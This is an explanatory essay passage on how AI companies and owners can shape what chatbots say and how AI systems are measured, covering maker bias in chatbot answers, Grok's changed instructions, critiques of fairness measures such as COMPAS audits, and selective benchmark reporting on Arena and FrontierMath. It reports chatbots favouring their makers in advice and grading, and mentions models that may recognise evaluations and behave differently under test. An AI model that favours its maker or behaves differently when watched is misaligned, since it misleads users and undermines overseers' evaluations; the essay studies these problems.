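A chatbot can lean towards one company without anyone paying for it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested models by asking how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned a possible investment in one AI company. The company's name should not affect the answer, since the question is about the whole industry. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

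In another test, a user had to choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the duller job was at Anthropic, and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summary of the paper was also more favourable to moving. A user who received this list could not tell that another user had received a different one. The model mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but most other models did not mention bias.

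Betley and colleagues warn that many of these biases are small, and that the tests do not rank companies fairly because most of the tests were developed on Claude. Some of the biases were also easy to remove. When Claude graded answers labelled with the names of different models, it favoured those with an Anthropic name, although a single model had written them all. It stopped doing so when told to look only at the information needed for a fair assessment.

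People do ask chatbots about careers and investments, and the makers control the training, but it is unclear whether that control explains the bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two AI systems' names beside each. GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and Gemini when it was told nothing about its identity. It matched the words in GPT's favour 94% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and 0.2% of the time when told it was Gemini.

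In these tests, the model's preference follows whatever name it has been given, so it does not seem to be a fixed loyalty to the company that trained it. Models may have learned to associate "me" with "good" from human writing, in which case the bias would be unintended. But each company tells its own chatbot its name, so the bias can still favour the company in practice. The companies now know about the bias, and it is reasonable to ask, as with the sensors, how quickly they would fix one that favoured a competitor.

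Companies increasingly use models to judge text, so a preference for its own writing would be another way for a model to favour its maker. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment and finds that the models preferred machine-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. All five models tested picked product descriptions written by GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The author discloses a business selling measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can recompute the numbers from public data.

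None of these studies measured what the makers gained. Only an experiment in which people actually invested or changed jobs could show whether a slightly more favourable answer brings a company any money or staff.

### Makers' politics and the changes to Grok

An owner may want influence rather than money. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a fresh conversation and asked how positive the writer seemed about the person. This avoids asking a model for its opinions directly, which tends to produce unstable answers. But because each model rated its own descriptions, a difference between two models might come from the ratings rather than the descriptions.

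Western models were more favourable to figures associated with equality and minority rights, while Russian models were more favourable to figures associated with nationalisation and the Soviet Union. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

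The title suggests that the creators cause these differences, but the same model also gave different assessments when questioned in a different language. This points to the training text, since Russian sources describe Gorbachev differently from English ones whoever builds the model. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, when a company shapes the finished model's behaviour, and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If so, the makers' control matters more than the data. Even then, a government may share that control, because Chinese law requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values".

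Showing that the results depart from the target quantity is harder still. Buyl and colleagues decline to say which models are biased and which are neutral, and cite Foucault for the view that neutrality is not a coherent aim. There is no correct level of warmth towards Gorbachev to compare a model's answers with, so the study can show that models' answers reflect a point of view, but not that the models' owners have captured them.

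The changes to Grok give better evidence about an owner's control, because some of the chatbot's instructions became public. In February 2025, users found that Grok had a standing instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk's company, xAI, removed it and said that an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing the instructions.

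In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Within days the chatbot was praising Hitler, and the company deleted the instruction and apologised. Later that month, people testing the new Grok 4 saw it search for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and Gaza, and xAI rewrote the instructions again.

The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok for *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). Between May and July, the chatbot's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects.

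Whether birth rates are the greatest threat is a matter of opinion, so that change shows control without a clear error. The February instruction is much closer to capture. X's users treat Grok as a fact-checker, and while the instruction was in place, Grok was supposed to leave out evidence against Musk, its owner. Whether or not Musk knew about the instruction, a body with no stake in his reputation would not have written it. However, we can only presume that he benefited. No study has measured whether the instruction improved anyone's opinion of him, and the July posts probably harmed him.

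### When owners gave something up

Owners sometimes make changes that lower their own figures. At the start of 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook had begun to show fewer viral videos, which had cut the time people spent on the site by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. He said the company wanted people's time to be well spent. In the same period it changed its ranking to favour posts that friends and family would discuss. According to internal memos that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, staff later warned that this change rewarded outrage, and the company had also been worried about falling activity. People did spend less time on the site, but it is doubtful that users got all the benefit.

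In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep advertising out of Claude, giving up a source of income that OpenAI had just begun to use. But Anthropic advertised the promise during the Super Bowl, and it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, who may value a chatbot without adverts. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o is a better example, because the users in the trial had preferred that version.

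A change that helps users can sometimes benefit the system's owner too, even if it seems to hurt the owner at first. Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that when they sent some users only the most important notifications, those users initially visited less. Over about a year the loss shrank and then became a gain, and the users were happier as well. A trial of a few weeks would have shown only the drop in visits, which would have given the company a reason to keep sending the other notifications.

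## Can a fairness measure take the owner's objective for granted?

Auditors often check an algorithm with a fairness measure, a tool that compares how the algorithm treats different groups of people. The result depends on what counts as a good reason for treating people differently. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argue that under leading fairness measures, serving the owner's objective counts as a good reason. If they are right, an algorithm can pass the check because it serves its owner well.

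### A profit-maximiser that passes

In Kasy and Abebe's model, a decision-maker "treats" some people and not others. Treating someone may mean hiring them, lending them money or keeping them in jail before trial. The decision-maker maximises

E[W · (M − c)]

This is Kasy's hiring formula, where W is the decision (1 to treat, 0 not to), M is the return from treating someone and c is the cost. Kasy and Abebe call M "merit", but it means only what the decision-maker cares about. Nobody can see M in advance, so the decision-maker predicts it from the person's known features, X, and treats everyone whose predicted return, m(X), exceeds c.

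Predictive parity compares the average merit of the treated people in two groups, labelled A = 1 and A = 0:

π = E[M | W = 1, A = 1] − E[M | W = 1, A = 0]

An algorithm satisfies predictive parity when π is zero. Kasy and Abebe show that this always happens under three conditions:

1. Prediction is perfect, so m(X) = M for everyone.
2. The decision-maker maximises its objective without any constraint, so it treats exactly those people for whom m(X) > c.
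3. W and M can each be only 0 or 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Perfect prediction means that the decision-maker knows M, so it treats the people for whom M > c. If c lies between 0 and 1, a person with M = 0 falls short and a person with M = 1 qualifies. Everyone it treats therefore has a merit of 1. The average is 1 in both groups, and the difference is zero. (The paper takes for granted that c lies in this range and that each group contains someone worth treating.)

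In a simple example, 100 Green and 100 Blue applicants apply for a job. A good hire returns 1, a bad hire returns 0, and hiring anyone costs 0.1. Most Greens went to good schools and most Blues to poor ones, so 60 Greens and 20 Blues would be good hires. An employer with perfect predictions hires exactly those 80 people. Average merit among the hired is 1 in both groups, so the hiring satisfies predictive parity, even though Greens are three times as likely to get a job.

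Perfect prediction is unrealistic, but Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, proves that an employer close to the maximum profit is also close to satisfying several common fairness measures. The employer's profit has to be very close to the maximum, though. Suppose the employer also hires 15 Blues who turn out to be bad hires. Its profit falls from 72 to 70.5, about 2%. But only 20 of its 35 Blue employees are good hires, so their average merit is 0.57, against 1 for the Greens. An auditor would report a large bias in favour of Blues.

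### Three criticisms

Kasy and Abebe's first criticism is that these measures treat any inequality that merit can justify as fair, even if the differences in merit came from something like the Blues' poor schools. Better prediction can even make hiring "fairer" while making incomes less equal. Before the employer had its software, it might have known only each applicant's group. Even a Blue applicant had a 20% chance of being a good hire, which was worth more than the cost of 0.1, so the employer hired all 200 applicants. That hiring failed predictive parity, because average merit was 0.6 among Greens and 0.2 among Blues. With perfect predictions, the employer passes and its profit rises from 60 to 72, but 40 Greens and 80 Blues lose their jobs.

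The measures also ignore everything outside the decision. In one of the paper's examples, half the people in each group are good hires, but everyone in one group starts with one unit of wealth and everyone in the other starts with none. A job adds one unit. The government pays employers to hire from the poorer group, so they hire everyone in it, plus the good hires from the richer group. With 100 people in each group, 150 people end up with one unit and 50 with two. When the government abolishes the subsidy, employers hire only on merit. Their hiring now satisfies predictive parity, which it did not before, but 50 people in the poorer group have nothing.

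Finally, equal averages across groups don't measure inequality within them. In a small version of another example from Kasy and Abebe, four Greens would return 0, 1, 2 and 3, four Blues would return 1, 1, 2 and 2, and hiring each person costs 0.7. A perfectly informed employer hires everyone except the Green who would return 0. The Greens it hires return 2 on average and the Blues 1.5, so the employer fails predictive parity. This is why the result needs its third condition. If a law demands parity, the employer can comply by rejecting the two Blues who would return 1. Both averages are then 2, but two people have lost their jobs and nobody has gained one. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues also argue that popular fairness constraints often harm people in marginalised groups, and can even leave every group worse off.

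### Measuring inequality instead

Kasy and Abebe would rather ask how an algorithm changes the distribution of something that matters to the people it affects, such as income or time in jail. An auditor first has to choose this outcome, the population to study and a measure of inequality, ν. It could be the variance of incomes or the gap between two groups' averages. The auditor then estimates n(x), which is how much ν changes when the algorithm treats a person with features x. The effect of replacing one algorithm with another is roughly

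Δν ≈ α · average of [Δw(x) · n(x)]

Here Δw(x) is the change in the probability of treating someone with features x, and α is the share of the population that the algorithm covers. (The paper also uses this framework to work out whose welfare a decision rule implicitly favours.)

If a job adds £10,000 to a person's yearly income, hiring everybody adds £10,000 per applicant in both groups. Switching to the perfect predictor reduces the average gain to £6,000 per Green applicant and £2,000 per Blue applicant, creating a £4,000 gap that predictive parity does not measure.

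The new measure also has problems. If only 2% of each group applied for these jobs, the gap across the whole population is just £80. Almost any single employer would look harmless, even if a thousand employers used the same software. The result also depends on what the auditor compares the algorithm with. If the employer had previously hired 60 Greens and no Blues, the perfect predictor would narrow the gap from £6,000 to £4,000.

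Kasy and Abebe tried their method on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They counted a score above 4 as treatment and compared the actual scores with two imaginary alternatives. One lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one. The other gave the maximum score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the minimum to everyone else.

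| Scenario | Share of those scoring above 4 who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Range of the middle half of jail times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 days |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 days |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. Between the adjusted and the actual scores, the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles, from about 12 days to 23.5. Kasy and Abebe's figures show the gap shrinking slightly in the last step, to 23 days, although they write that inequality between the races grows there too. The spread among defendants in general does grow in that step. Some of this growth probably comes from giving everyone either the highest or the lowest score.

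The estimates of jail time also assume that defendants with the same recorded features got different scores more or less at random. Abebe and Kasy (2021) call this assumption "not credible, but useful for illustration" in their slides for a talk on the paper. So the table can show how the two measures differ, but it is poor evidence of what any change to COMPAS would do.

### What fairness measures can still catch

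Prejudice often costs an employer money, and when it does, predictive parity can detect it. Suppose half the applicants in each group have a 90% chance of being good hires, the other half have a 60% chance, and hiring someone costs half of what a good hire is worth. An unprejudiced employer hires them all. A prejudiced one hires every Green applicant but only the Blues with a 90% chance. Then 90% of its Blue employees turn out to be good hires, compared with 75% of its Green ones, which shows that Blues faced a higher bar. Economists have used the same reasoning to study police searches. If officers find drugs less often when they search Black drivers' cars, they may be searching those drivers on weaker evidence.

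The test can fail an unprejudiced employer and pass a prejudiced one. In an example of Kasy's, an employer with no prejudice but limited information hires everyone with a certain feature. All applicants with that feature from one group are good hires, but only three-quarters of those from the other group are. Hiring them all is still the most profitable policy, but it fails predictive parity. In the original example with perfect predictions, an employer who disliked Blues could hire only ten of the 20 good ones and still pass, because average merit among the Blues it hired would be 1.

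A measure called equality of opportunity would expose that employer by comparing the share of good applicants hired from each group, which would be 60 out of 60 for Greens and 10 out of 20 for Blues. But it still relies on the employer's idea of a good applicant, so the employer who hires all 80 good applicants passes this test too.

Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets the job, without considering merit. The shares here are 60% and 20%, so the hiring fails the test. Courts and regulators in the United States often take a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination, and the ratio here is 33%. Kasy accepts that his criticism does not apply to this measure, though American law partly restores the owner's objective by allowing unequal results that a "business necessity" explains. Demographic parity is also crude, because an employer who hired by tossing a coin would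 be expected to satisfy it.

A simpler defence is that auditors don't have to use the owner's definition of merit. For example, the researchers who studied the health-care algorithm substituted health for M when they compared equally ill patients. Kasy treats this as a case where the provider had mismeasured its own aim, but the comparison would have worked just as well if the provider had cared only about money. An auditor could likewise define a good applicant as someone who could do the job after six months' training, and many of the Blues the employer rejected might then qualify.

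### Is the algorithm the right thing to measure?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that both sides of this argument pay too much attention to the algorithm. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the officials who use the algorithm and the rights of people who want to appeal. We can learn little about what happens to anyone from the algorithm's statistics alone. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and describes the experience as half a decade of disillusionment.

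In one of his best examples, judges in Kentucky began to use risk scores in bail decisions, and white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, Black and white defendants gained about equally. No fairness measure computed from the scores alone could have shown this.

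Narayanan also worries about what fairness measures leave undiscussed. If COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still object to the state jailing defendants for crimes they might commit later. Hiring software might treat men and women alike and still be useless. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, no vendor has let outsiders test whether it predicts job performance. One such tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video.

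Narayanan credits the fairness movement with some successes. Amazon, for example, scrapped a tool for screening CVs after finding it was biased against women. He accepts fairness statistics as diagnostics that can warn of discrimination in the wider system, but objects to using them as constraints that an algorithm must satisfy. He also admits it is hard to test whether such small improvements delay deeper reform.

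Narayanan's alternative is to study and design "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and algorithms make decisions together. His view also causes some trouble for Kasy and Abebe, whose audit begins with a choice of outcome and inequality measure. Following a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, he holds that officials mostly discover what they value by choosing between specific policies. A council that had to pick ν in the abstract might not know what it was agreeing to, and would probably do better if it first saw what two or three algorithms would do to real applicants.

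Narayanan thinks democratic politics should decide how much inequality to accept. In 2016 journalists found that white Americans were more than twice as likely as Black Americans to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Scholars can write a definition of fairness to support almost any view of what Amazon should have done, so Narayanan doesn't think a definition can settle the matter. That seems right, but the public could argue about Amazon's delivery areas only because someone had compared the two groups, and demographic parity is based on roughly the same comparison.

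### Capture or a limited definition?

Kasy writes that common fairness definitions encode the interests of capital owners rather than those of disadvantaged groups, and he calls the substitution a "remarkably successful, ideological sleight of hand". Capture requires control, however, and employers did not write predictive parity. Economists used it to detect prejudice, and computer scientists took it up as part of a movement led, according to Narayanan, by civil rights groups, academics and journalists. Predictive parity is lenient towards profit-maximisers because of how it defines merit, and nothing suggests that they arranged this. Not all fairness definitions share this limit.

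Control matters more when an owner chooses which measure to cite. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias and defended the scores partly on the grounds of predictive parity.

Both sides could be right about their figures. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A score labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and 80% of those labels are correct in each group. The score misses 20% of reoffenders in both groups, but it wrongly labels ten of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (20%) and only four of the 80 in the second (5%). If reoffending rates differ between groups and some high-risk labels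 are wrong, no useful score can give both groups the same share of correct high-risk labels, the same share of missed reoffenders and the same share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk.

Northpointe had an obvious interest in the measure that its product passed, and if the error rates had come out equal, it would probably have cited those. Still, predictive parity has a rationale that doesn't depend on Northpointe's interest, and anyone with ProPublica's data could calculate the error rates too. An employer that keeps its records private can prevent outsiders from calculating other measures. It can truthfully report that its Green and Blue employees are equally profitable. If it picks that measure because its hiring passes, and tells applicants that its hiring is "fair", the measure is captured, because applicants may take "fair" to mean that Greens and Blues have similar chances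 of a job.

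## Who controls the tests by which AI systems are judged?

An AI company usually announces a new model with a set of benchmark scores, which buyers, investors and journalists use to compare it with other models. The company chooses which scores to publish, much as Northpointe chose its fairness measure, and outsiders rarely see the others.

Several people make decisions about a score before it reaches an announcement:

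| Step | Who usually decides | What they may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks and write the answers | Academics, specialist test-makers or AI companies | Citations, fees, or a test that suits their own models |
| Decide who sees the questions | The test-maker, sometimes with its funder | Money for the test-maker, and a chance for the funder to practise |
| Run the test | The developer or the test-maker | A higher score from more attempts, better tools or more computing time |
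| Choose which version of the model to enter | The developer, under the test-maker's rules | A higher rank |
| Choose which benchmarks to announce | The developer | Customers, investment and press coverage |

A single company can make all of these decisions, and it can gain at every step without falsifying anything.

### What companies announce

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Even the most popular, AIME, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two announcements may therefore find few benchmarks that appear in both.

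Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was built to measure coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Musk's company xAI listed it under "Coding" for one model and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" for another.

Companies increasingly write the tests too. Developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, and more than half of these came out in 2025. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%.

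Much of this has innocent explanations. A mathematics test is irrelevant to a model that makes videos, and the company that develops a new ability may be the first to need a test for it. Baack and colleagues also studied only announcements, which are advertising, and left out the technical documents in which companies report more results. None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias or resistance to attack, for example, but companies usually cover these in the technical documents.

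The study can't show whether the selection flattered any company's model. To show that it did, someone would have to run the benchmarks a company left out and find that its model did worse on them. Some of the choices look careless rather than self-serving. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in announcements came after that report, even though errors in the answer key probably lower every good model's score.

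### Why the best of several scores is too high

Selection inflates a score even when every test is honest. Imagine that a developer has *n* versions of a model, all equally good, with a true score of μ. The test measures each one with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will on average be

E[highest score] = μ + eₙ · σ

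Here eₙ is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two versions, the scores differ by 1.13σ on average. Their midpoint is right on average, so the higher score is too high by half that difference, or 0.56σ.

| Versions tested | eₙ | Average overstatement if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
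| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

The bond issuer who asked three honest rating agencies and hired the most generous one gained in the same way. The gain grows slowly after the first few versions. It shrinks as the test gets longer, because quadrupling the number of questions or votes halves the random error.

### Meta's 27 variants

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard on which this kind of selection matters. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula that also predicts future votes:

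Probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests. With a lead of 11 points, it should win just under 52%, but where many models have similar scores, 11 points can move a model up several places in the ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many unnamed versions of a model at once and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

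Singh and colleagues then tried this themselves by entering the same small model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two scores for the identical models had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but the same noise lets a company raise its score by entering a model more than once and publishing only the best result. The margins were about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 11 if they are the usual 95% margins. Two entries of the same model would then differ by about 12 points on average, and a company that could hide the lower score would overstate the model's true score by an average of about 6 points.

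The two sides disagree more about how much a company gains from testing many versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the 100-point figure depended on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Under the formula above, that implies a random error of about 5 points, which would give 27 equally good versions a gain of about 10 points.

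Arena also pointed out that the gain fades as new votes come in. If the first 3,000 votes overstate a model's score by 11 points and the next 3,000 are unbiased, the combined score is about 5.5 points too high. After 30,000 votes the error is about 1 point. But Arena used to publish a privately tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. The score journalists saw on launch day could therefore rest entirely on the votes the company had used to choose that model.

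In response, Arena promised to mark such scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had been cast, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and, assuming the same random error, still gain about 8 points. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

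Versions of a model usually differ in quality, so a company may also find one that really is better. Arena considers this good because it thinks a benchmark should help people find the best model. Users benefit if they want what Arena's voters want and get the version that won, but neither is certain. Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different one. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, as saying that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

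Arena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any company could enter as many versions as Arena had room for. It had helped Cohere, where eight of the paper's 13 authors worked, test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by this answer, because a company that can discard dozens of lower scores still has an incentive to game the ranking.

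Another dispute is over the data developers get from Arena. Each contest gives the developer a real user's question, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't apply to human votes. It also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

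Arena sets the rules, but a company that chooses which of its results to publish controls part of the measurement. If it uses that control to publish a lucky score, readers get a figure that favours the company, which meets the working definition of epistemic capture. On Arena's own figures, the captured part is small. Arena began as an academic project and now sells evaluations to developers, so it has some reason to keep the largest ones happy. Singh and colleagues think some of the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies, and they don't accuse Arena of planning them.

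### The company that paid for the mathematics test

The research organisation Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and in December 2024 it announced a record score on it for its new model, o3. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its model on the problems.

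Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, responded in January 2025 that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open, especially with the mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but said Epoch was keeping back a set that OpenAI had not seen.

A set like this makes it possible to check for cheating. If a model solves 30% of the problems its developer has seen and 10% of equally hard problems the developer hasn't seen, the developer has probably used its access, whether or not it meant to. Similar results on both sets would be good evidence that it hadn't.

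In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25%. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time and that the two tests used different sets of problems. The gap is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, but it shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test.

Branford and Kraft think the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which seems too strong. OpenAI had the means to influence a measure it paid for, as the Gates Foundation did with its disease estimates, but nobody has shown that it used them. The foundation's grants were public, though, while OpenAI kept its funding secret. Readers in December 2024 could not take that funding into account, and neither could the mathematicians when they decided whether to write problems for the test.

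Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has since disclosed and corrected flaws in a benchmark that had errors in 42% of its problems. The disclosure is evidence that Epoch does not simply hide embarrassing results, although correcting wrong answers also tends to raise the scores of good models.

### Secret tests

A test-maker could hide the questions to stop developers from training for them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between a test-maker who wants models to be good at everything society needs and a developer who wants a high score. The test-maker knows only some of the tasks that matter, and the developer may know others.

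Suppose coding, mathematics and medical advice are equally important, but the test-maker has tests only for coding and mathematics. If it publishes which tasks it tests, the developer has no reason to work on medical advice. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tests can guarantee the best result for society when the test-maker's knowledge is incomplete.

If the test-maker keeps its tests secret and scores the AI system on one of them at random, a developer who thinks all three tasks are equally likely to come up will work equally hard on each. The test-maker has no medical test, but the developer doesn't know that. In the theoretical model, the loss to society depends on how far the developer's guess about the test differs from what society needs.

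The secret leaks out with use. If the test-maker reveals *k* tasks in each round, and there are *N* possible tasks, then under favourable starting assumptions the loss after *t* rounds is at most

4B · kt / (kt + N)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 in each round, the limit is 0.19B after one round and 0.92B after six. After seven rounds it exceeds B. Since society can't lose more than B, the formula then guarantees nothing.

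Using ten tasks per round would make the guarantee last about five times as long but more than double the random error in each score. Larger random error increases the benefit of entering many versions and publishing the best. Truong and colleagues conclude that the test-maker has to keep adding new kinds of tasks, guided by outside feedback, because new questions of the same kinds would not be enough.

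*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market over 40 monthly rounds, with six developers, a test-maker, a regulator, a media outlet, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models make the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator. Each AI model on the market has six abilities, including coding, communication and safety. Customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on how strong the model is in the abilities they need.

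Hiding the test questions and the weight given to each ability narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks. But a secret test can still mislead buyers. On a few benchmarks, secrecy widened the gap because the hidden weights favored abilities that those customers cared less about.

Dave and colleagues' simulation assumes that benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, and too little to communication early on and to safety later. Each developer's published score is also its highest to date, so it can rise through luck alone, as it does when a company picks the best of several versions. They describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and we can't use it to estimate how large these gaps are in the real market.

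Secrecy also gives the test-maker more power. Truong and colleagues assume that the test-maker wants what society wants, but one that depended on a single developer's money could favour that developer, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes keeping the questions secret, publishing the procedures and putting an independent body in charge.

The same paper explains why test-makers may need a rich sponsor. A good benchmark helps many people who never pay for it, so its maker recovers only part of its value. If another year of expert checking costs £1 million and is worth a total of £5 million to the people who use the scores, it benefits society overall. A test-maker that can recover only a tenth of that value would still lose £500,000 by doing it. Public funding could cover the loss, but AI developers also have the money, and they have a stake in the results.

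### Influence without a plan

Some critics think the problem goes beyond particular deals. Branford and Kraft argue that high scores bring a laboratory prestige, trust and citations, and that these rewards go increasingly to the few that can afford to compete, so smaller laboratories have to chase targets that suit richer ones. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, they call this a structural injustice, one that arises from normal practices that are each defensible on their own. They describe several of its harms, including the marginalisation of some researchers and users, as forms of oppression.

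Their evidence for the concentration of rewards is stronger than their evidence for oppression. A small laboratory that can't afford to compete may simply have a weaker model. Their argument still explains how benchmarks can favour powerful companies without anyone manipulating a test. This advantage alone is not epistemic capture, because a rich laboratory can earn a high score honestly.

Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, describes another process that nobody has to intend. Researchers start by treating a benchmark as evidence of an ability, such as reasoning. They build systems to do well on it, and eventually they define the ability as success on the benchmark. Something similar happened to people who came to define "the best school" by the American law school rankings.

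*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, applies Goodhart's law to AI oversight. It compares developers to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and made the car run more cleanly during them. An AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, and there is evidence that some models can recognise evaluations.

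The essay's claim that nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it is overstated, because a finished model doesn't improve on later tests merely by taking one. Its developer has to train it further, using the results or similar tasks, and can decide not to. The essay's two recommendations are sensible either way. Benchmarks would expire unless somebody revalidated them, and oversight would use several evaluators with different incentives, so that one company couldn't win them all over.

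Companies can also influence what governments measure. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts held in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting as an important way for the industry to influence American policy. This can include choosing the measures of harm, fairness or safety that officials discuss. One AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics. A company could do well on such a measure even if its products put people out of work.

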